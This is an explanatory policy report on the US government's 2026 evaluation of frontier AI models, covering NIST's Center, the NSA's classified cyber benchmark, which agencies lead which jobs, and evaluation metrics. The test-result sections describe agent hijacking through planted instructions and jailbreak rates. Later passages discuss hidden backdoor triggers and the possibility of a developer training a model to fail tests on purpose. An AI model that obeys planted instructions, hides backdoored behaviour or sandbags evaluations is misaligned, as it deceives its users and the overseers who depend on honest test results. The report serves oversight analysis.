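# Who should lead the US government's evaluation of AI models: NIST's role, the division of work among agencies, and common performance metrics

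## The agencies involved and what it means to lead

Several US government agencies test advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. The agencies mainly want to find out how people could misuse a model, for example to break into computer networks or make a chemical weapon. Developers provide their models under voluntary agreements. The agencies disagree about which of them should be in charge, and during 2026 the Commerce Department, several White House offices and the backers of an intelligence-run center competed for control of the testing.

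Commerce had the early advantage because it already had a testing unit. The unit, called "the Center" here, has changed its name twice and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. In early May 2026, Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Days later, the Center took down the web page announcing the agreements. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). The Post's sources described the conflict between Commerce and national security aides as a "knife fight". At about the same time, the national cyber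 director, a White House official, was proposing a new center for model evaluation under the Director of National Intelligence.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the Center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the Center, and a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former government officials said that by November the Center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

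### What a model evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how secure it is. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a computer criminal. The tester collects 50 small programs, each with one known security flaw and one secret file. On a computer cut off from the internet, the tester gives the model each program in turn and tells it to find the flaw and use it to read the file. The model solves a task if it correctly reports the file's contents, so a model that solved 30 of the 50 would score 60%.

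To decide what to do about a score, the agency needs a threshold fixed in advance. For example, it might advise the developer to add safeguards before release if a model scores above 50%. This model, at 60%, is over that threshold, but it would have passed if the agency had set the threshold at 65%. Setting a threshold means judging how much risk to accept, which requires different expertise from measuring the score.

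The 50 programs and the rule for counting a success make up a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets a tester compare models. The metric is the quantity the tester reports. Here it is the share of tasks solved, but it could also be the cost per solved task, and the two can rank models differently. If one model solves 30 tasks for $300 and a second solves 20 for $40, the first has the higher score but costs $10 per solved task instead of $2, so a criminal with little money might well prefer the second.

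Results also depend heavily on elicitation: the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. The number of attempts shows this most simply. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance of at least one success is 20% with one try and 89% with ten. The true gain is usually smaller because real tries are not independent, and a model that misreads a task once will tend to misread it again. Two agencies that allow different numbers of tries could therefore report very different success rates for the same model on the same programs.

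Test results also depend on the tools used with a model. Uren recounts how Mozilla found about 270 bugs in its Firefox browser with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla's engineers largely credited their harnesses, the software around a model that steers it and filters its output. With good harnesses, even older models found many unknown flaws. A tester who uses only a bare prompt may badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

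The last basic term is held-out data, meaning test items that the tester keeps from developers. If the 50 programs and their solutions are on the public internet, a model may have seen them in training, and a high score may reflect little more than memorization. Keeping the items secret prevents this, but it also means outsiders cannot check them.

Agencies care most about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and pre-deployment testing (testing before a developer releases a model). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, nobody can take them back.

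### NIST and the Center

NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot forbid a product, fine a company or order anyone to submit to a test. It works through measurement and voluntary standards, which companies adopt because customers or other agencies ask for them or because contracts require them. NIST (2026) calls itself the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards, and most of its work does not involve AI. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. A NIST document becomes binding only when a body with the authority to make it so, such as Congress, a regulator or a purchasing office, writes it into a rule or contract.

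The Center is not meant to regulate AI either. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick describing it in May 2025 as a place to find out whether a model is safe, and adding, "we're not going to regulate it."

The Center began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* dates its founding to November 2023; Uren puts it in 2024, the year of its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and one source had seen a draft announcement that left its responsibilities largely unchanged. In June 2025 Lutnick chose a name without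 the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the U.S. Department of Commerce said that it would continue to operate within NIST. The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order changes only the label, since "SI" covers whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. By 30 September NIST had retitled its topic page on AI *Super intelligence*, and by 12 October Reuters was using the Center's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

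On the Center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the mandate opens by making it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Six tasks follow:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
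- lead assessments of what American and adversary systems can do, of how widely foreign systems are in use, and of the state of international competition
- lead assessments of security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors
- coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and on the tests themselves
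- represent US interests abroad against what the administration regards as burdensome foreign regulation, and work with NIST staff on international standards

The word "unclassified" in the second task is the most important limit in the mandate. Some of the most serious questions about a model, such as whether it could defeat a particular defense that the government relies on, involve classified information, and the Center has no claim to lead those evaluations. Oddly, NIST attaches the limit to evaluations of national security risks but not to the assessments of American and adversary systems in the next task. A test of a Chinese model's hacking ability could fall under either task, and the mandate does not settle who would lead it. The mandate also gives the Center no power to delay or block a release.

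The Center's legal basis also seems weak. Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, re-established it, so a later secretary could presumably abolish it. In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* called for the Center to be "authorized" and its mission protected from political turnover, and urged Congress to give it more money and "interagency levers". There would have been no reason to request these if the Center already had them.

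The worry about turnover proved justified in the following months. According to ABC News, the Center hired a director in April who was fired within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), in a letter to Commerce, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both. The head of NIST has since also served as the Center's acting director. The Center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

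### The other bodies

Four of the other bodies work on national security. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, its director designates the "covered frontier models", which are those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, which is itself a large user of AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies, and its head, Jay Clayton, became the administration's "AI czar" in October 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines defend their networks.

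Three civilian agencies have a narrower stake. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it has the supercomputers and nuclear expertise that some tests need. The Treasury looks after the stability of the financial system, which AI-enabled hacking could threaten. The June order gives it tasks alongside the NSA and CISA (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government and runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can use AI models.

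The remaining three are White House offices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and sets the rules that agencies follow when they buy and use AI. Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Cairncross, coordinates federal cyber policy. None of the three is a testing laboratory, but two of them have joined the contest over who directs the testers.

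### Four jobs inside the word "lead"

When officials argue over who should lead, they may have any of four jobs in mind.

One job is contact with developers, which includes negotiating agreements, obtaining models before release and serving as the office that companies call. The May 2026 agreements are an example. Another is running the tests, as the Center did in April 2026 when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek had already published the weights, so the Center tested the model without an agreement or any contact with the company. A third job is setting methods, or deciding what counts as a sound test and how to report it. NIST's AI 800-3, for instance, urges evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results, and the Center is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves a person's ability to carry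 out a task.

After an evaluation, someone has to advise on or decide what to do about the result. For cars, one agency does nearly all of this work. According to ABC News, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and prescribes safety standards. The Center can evaluate AI models and give advice, but it cannot prescribe safety standards for them.

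Testing and purchasing are easy to separate in practice. Under a memorandum of understanding with GSA, the Center supports the evaluation of models that the government is considering for USAi. The Center provides the testing expertise, and GSA decides what to buy. Agencies can also share the testing. The Center leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which began with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

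Once these jobs are separated, the quarrels of 2026 look less like one dispute. The cyber director's pitch for a center under ODNI was mainly about who runs the tests. Uren responds that no single agency has all the expertise. The intelligence agencies know hacking well, but biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's specialty, so Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should help assess models without owning the whole process. That is a good argument against giving every test to one agency, but it applies much less to the choice of which office deals with the companies, since a developer might reasonably want a single point of contact. The October plan to have senior Center officials answer to Kratsios and Cairncross would have left the laboratory work where it was and mainly affected who hears the results first and who decides how to respond.

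But the jobs depend on one another. An agency that controls access to a model before release can decide when every other agency gets to test it, and for how long. An official deciding whether a score of 60% is alarming relies on whoever chose the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools.

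## How NIST's center tests a model

American companies usually sign an agreement and give the Center access to their models, often before release, and the results mostly stay confidential. The Center needs no agreement to test a Chinese model whose weights are public, and it can publish the results. Outsiders therefore know the Center's methods mainly from its reports on Chinese models.

### What the agreements provide

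OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, called memoranda of understanding, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the Center access to its major new models before and after release. The Center would also research with them how to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding".

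Besides early access, the Center gets confidential sharing of results and a waiver of the company's terms of service, according to a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026). The waiver lets testers jailbreak a model, or trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse. Doing this through an ordinary customer account could break the company's rules. Developers also frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's May 2026 announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

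The May agreements also cover testing before and after release, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House policy document, but did not say which terms had changed.

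NIST has not announced any requirement that the companies submit every model, delay a release until testing ends, or fix what the Center finds. A company that declines to sign faces no penalty from the Center. The Center could presumably still test that company's public product, but only after release, with the company's filters in place and without the waiver.

NIST said in the May announcement that the Center had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST is the best source for this figure, but it published no list of the evaluations, so outsiders cannot check it. The count also seems to include evaluations done both before and after release, and one model could account for several. The figure therefore does not mean that the Center tested 40 models before the public could use them.

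### Choosing the tests

The Center tests models' general abilities, such as programming and mathematics, and their dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It also tests how well AI agents resist attack. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks with little supervision.

Some of the benchmarks are public, and others are the Center's own, such as PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The Center keeps PortBench private and scores each rewritten program on hidden test cases.

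Outside partners also supply private tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale AI and the Center built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The government chose the subject, experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Many of the questions concern procedures that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous.

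Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that Scale withheld the questions and that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. That split seems sensible, but it was slow to produce a test. Scale and the Center announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later.

### Running the model

The Center's best-documented test is of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the Center ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using Z.ai's online service. The Center chose a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check for setup errors, the staff reran two public benchmarks and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported. They also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, on which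 the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

For most tasks with many steps, the Center gives every model the same agent software and a fixed budget. It counts the budget in weighted tokens, a token being a short piece of text, often part of a word:

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,T.$$

Here $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ is the number of distinct tokens it reads, and $T$ is the total number it reads, including text it reads again at each step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones, but rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted use is 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 715,000. The limit for PortBench is one million, so this agent could continue. A fixed limit makes the comparison fair, but an attacker with more money could run the model for longer and might get further.

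The Center also has to decide whether to leave on a model's system-level safeguards, which are filters around the model that block dangerous requests or answers. To measure capability, it used versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic models with these filters off, because a blocked request would look like a failure. It tested safeguards on versions with the filters on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either case, since someone who downloads the weights gets none.

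### DeepSeek, September 2025

The Center's first report on a Chinese developer compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the staff used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

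The Center compared how much different models cost to reach a similar level of performance on 13 benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, an American model, cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

The security tests covered two kinds of attack, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on frontier American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

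The Center also asked the models 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick summed this up as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The software developer Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and said there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. But NIST did not allege any of these in its summary of the findings. The Center also ran the models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted, so its tests could not have shown what DeepSeek's own app does with users' data.

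Hartford's criticism of the politics is stronger, but it applies more to how the results were presented than to the measurements. The AI Action Plan had told the Center to test Chinese models for party talking points and censorship, and a company choosing a model for a news service might well want those results. But whether a model repeats talking points is a separate question from whether it can write software, and Lutnick combined the two into a single verdict on whose AI is better. The Center was more careful than Lutnick. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, it called the results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" and said that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other.

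Whether Lutnick's verdict holds also depends on which American model is compared with DeepSeek's. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks. GPT-5 scored higher than V3.1 on all eight. V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with public weights, on every test except the two hacking tests. V3.1 also scored higher than Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. On capability alone, a company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could reasonably have picked DeepSeek's, though the security results would have been a good reason to hesitate.

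### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

The Center's next DeepSeek evaluation covered capability and cost, but not security or political content. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Staff had committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick tests to make DeepSeek look bad. They combined the scores with a statistical method borrowed from exam marking and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

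The private tests account for part of the difference. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On the private PortBench, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. PortBench may be harder, and so better at separating the strongest models from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same profile as V4 Pro, with 41% on PortBench and 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark where V4 Pro scored 74%. The gap between V4 Pro's public and private scores therefore doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek trained the model on the public tests.

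Under its stated rule for comparing costs, the Center excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The result varied by task partly because DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75) but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50).

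The Center counted only tasks that both models solved. This compares their costs on the same tasks but leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, which users still have to pay. The finding reversed one of NIST's main claims from September 2025, that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. The Center published it while Lutnick was still secretary, which is some evidence that its staff could report results that did not suit the administration.

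### GLM-5.2, July 2026

The Center judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, about four months old. These are the Center's main scores in percent, rounded:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
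| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 (estimated) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The last two rows hardly distinguish the models, since all five score 90% or more. The hacking tests and PortBench are much more informative.

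The Center did not compare costs this time, but its security tests were more detailed. It built a simulated office in which an agent handles emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted malicious instructions in them. For each model, it used separate practice scenarios to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured how often that attack worked. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The Center then used an automated system that keeps refining its attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted this system for longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

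The safeguard results depended on how the staff framed the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when the staff gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run the public benchmarks, but the office simulation, the safeguard questions and PortBench are private, and outsiders can't use the American models with their filters off. Even on the public tests, scores depend on the setup. Later in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, where the Center had just reported 21.4% with a standard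 error of 0.9 points. The difference is small but larger than one would expect from chance. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a partial check, having run its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

### Where the results go

After testing an American model, the Center shares the results with the developer in confidence so that the company can improve its safeguards, but the company decides what to change. The Center also passes findings to national security agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

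A report on an open-weight model serves different readers, mainly people deciding whether to use the model and officials tracking Chinese progress. It comes too late to affect the release. The Center finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published the results on July 17, a month after the model came out. By November the Center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

### What the tests miss

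These methods work well for ranking models on well-defined tasks and for checking a developer's claims against questions the model has not seen. They are less reliable for estimating the worst that someone could do with a model. The Center tested models without removing the refusals that developers had trained into them, even though users of an open-weight model can do so. It therefore describes its safeguard results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

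Poor access to a model can considerably narrow a test. When the Center and its British counterpart examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, Moonshot had not yet published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their hacking tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They also tested it on a simulated company network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately included a way in.

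Backdoors are even harder to detect. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a developer or intruder trains into a model and that appears only after a particular trigger. A trigger phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of $10{,}000^5 = 10^{20}$ phrases, far too many to try. Having the weights does not solve the problem. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told Congress in 2025 that there is "no good way of detecting" such backdoors. The Center's mandate includes looking for them, but a clean result from ordinary testing would be weak evidence that a model has none.

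Other questions require expertise that the Center may have to borrow. Its biology test for GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could look as dangerous as one that gave working ones. The Center needs specialists to tell them apart. Some of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified, so testers need security clearances as well as access to the model, as they do for questions about the government's own defenses.

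## How the classified test of cyber capabilities works

The government has a second test of AI models' hacking abilities besides the Center's, and most of its details are secret. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Most of the order concerns defending computer networks, but Section 3 sets up the test. It covers only hacking, and agencies look for biological, chemical and other dangers separately.

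### Who designs the test and who decides

In section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave three officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". The officials are the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director). The process must measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

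The three had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. So NIST can comment on the design of the test, but its advice isn't binding.

The NSA director makes the final decision on which models are covered, but must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, plus other Defense officials where appropriate. This list doesn't include Commerce or the Treasury, although the Treasury helps to develop the test. The NSA director could still ask NIST for its opinion, but the order doesn't require it. The Center signed its first agreements with developers almost two years before the order, yet it has no guaranteed say in which models the government treats as the most dangerous for hacking.

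The order is unclear about what the director decides. It says the director makes "such a determination", which refers to the previous sentence's determination of where to set the threshold, not whether a particular model passes it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took the phrase to mean the final decision on each model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director does both. That seems the most practical reading, since someone has to apply the threshold and the order gives the job to nobody else. But it gives one official both jobs, and the Federation objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

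The order also relies on existing budgets and leaves open which organizations build the benchmark and with what resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What developers can do under the framework

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This is meant to let organizations such as power companies find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use a similar model against them.

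Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its partners, though Breaking Defense (2026) described them as ending at publication. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. The order sets no date for the public release, which might follow one day later or two months later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still meet the framework's terms. The Congressional Research Service warned that a review could be too short to find the risks.

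Nobody has published a definition of a trusted partner. This matters commercially because a security company with early access to the best hacking model would have a head start on its rivals. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, expects the choice of partners to create tiers of companies with better and worse access. The choice could also matter politically. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Published criteria would make such a choice much harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write the criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

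### How voluntary the framework is

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress.

The NSA can buy access to a public model and test it without the developer's cooperation, but section 3 gives it no power to demand an unreleased model. Breaking Defense's point that there is no way to opt out of the NSA's oversight is therefore true only for public models.

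The government's actions soon raised doubts about whether the process was voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress called this licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June.

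The disclaimer in section 3 could not have prevented any of this, because it limits only section 3, and export controls rest on other legal powers. Both episodes are poor evidence of how the framework operates, because they came before it was complete, but they are much better evidence of the pressure on companies to join it. A developer that has watched the government take a competitor's model off the market will probably hesitate to refuse a request for early access, whatever the order's text allows.

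### What is known about the August framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the August 1 deadline. The official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the framework itself is unclassified. The White House had still not published it by mid-October.

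The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, so the framework's main effect may have been to formalize existing practice.

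According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. People briefed on the framework said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

The order's threshold depends only on what a model can do, whereas whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on how it compares with other models. A model that was among the best in August could drop out of that category by December without becoming any worse at hacking. With a fixed threshold, nearly every new model will pass as models improve, and the NSA will have far more of them to examine.

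The other difference is that the process excludes open models. This is strange, because testing before release matters most when nobody can take the weights back afterward. GLM-5.2, an open model, matched a closed model that was only about four months old in the Center's hacking tests, though the White House may have thought that open models were not yet good enough at hacking to need the process. If open models stay months rather than years behind closed ones, some will soon pass any fixed threshold.

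Much else is still undisclosed, including which companies take part, how many attempts a model gets during a test, and what tools it can use. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could disrupt the Center's joint testing with its British counterpart.

The NSA wants more access than the order describes. In late August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A practical reason for this is that the order provides for early access to covered models, but the NSA can't know whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. If the agency sees only the models that developers choose to submit, it could miss a dangerous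 one whose developer underestimated it.

Getting that access may be difficult. In June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review, although OpenAI, Google and others had already done so (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The NSA's parent, the Defense Department, has also been fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company is a "supply chain risk". Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during that dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The legal fight is an obvious problem for the NSA as a testing agency. NIST has this problem to a lesser degree, although its parent department imposed the export controls.

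A separate voluntary accord has moved faster in public. Trump signed it in September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, and called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will examine the companies' own controls, not measure how well a model can hack.

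### The argument over classifying the benchmark

A hacking test is more sensitive than a mathematics test because attackers could use the tasks themselves. For example, a task might require a model to break into a power company's control system through a flaw that the NSA knows about but the manufacturer doesn't. Publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. Even a list of the techniques in the test could help them. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

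Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of later models' training data, where they could distort the scores. A developer that knew the tasks and wanted to avoid a designation could train its model to fail them.

But the scores can be protected without classification. The Center keeps PortBench private and Scale AI withholds the DualChem questions, and neither is classified. Classification restricts the material to people with security clearances, which makes sense mainly for tasks that use secret flaws or methods. The NSA may well have many such tasks, but outsiders cannot know what share of the benchmark they make up.

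The biggest drawback of classifying the test is that outsiders can't check the threshold or how reliably the test applies it. On a benchmark of 100 independent tasks with a threshold of 50%, for example, a model with a 45% chance of solving each task would still reach the threshold by luck about 18% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen only about 0.1% of the time. A statistician could work this out from the threshold and the number of tasks, without seeing the tasks, but the government has not released these figures.

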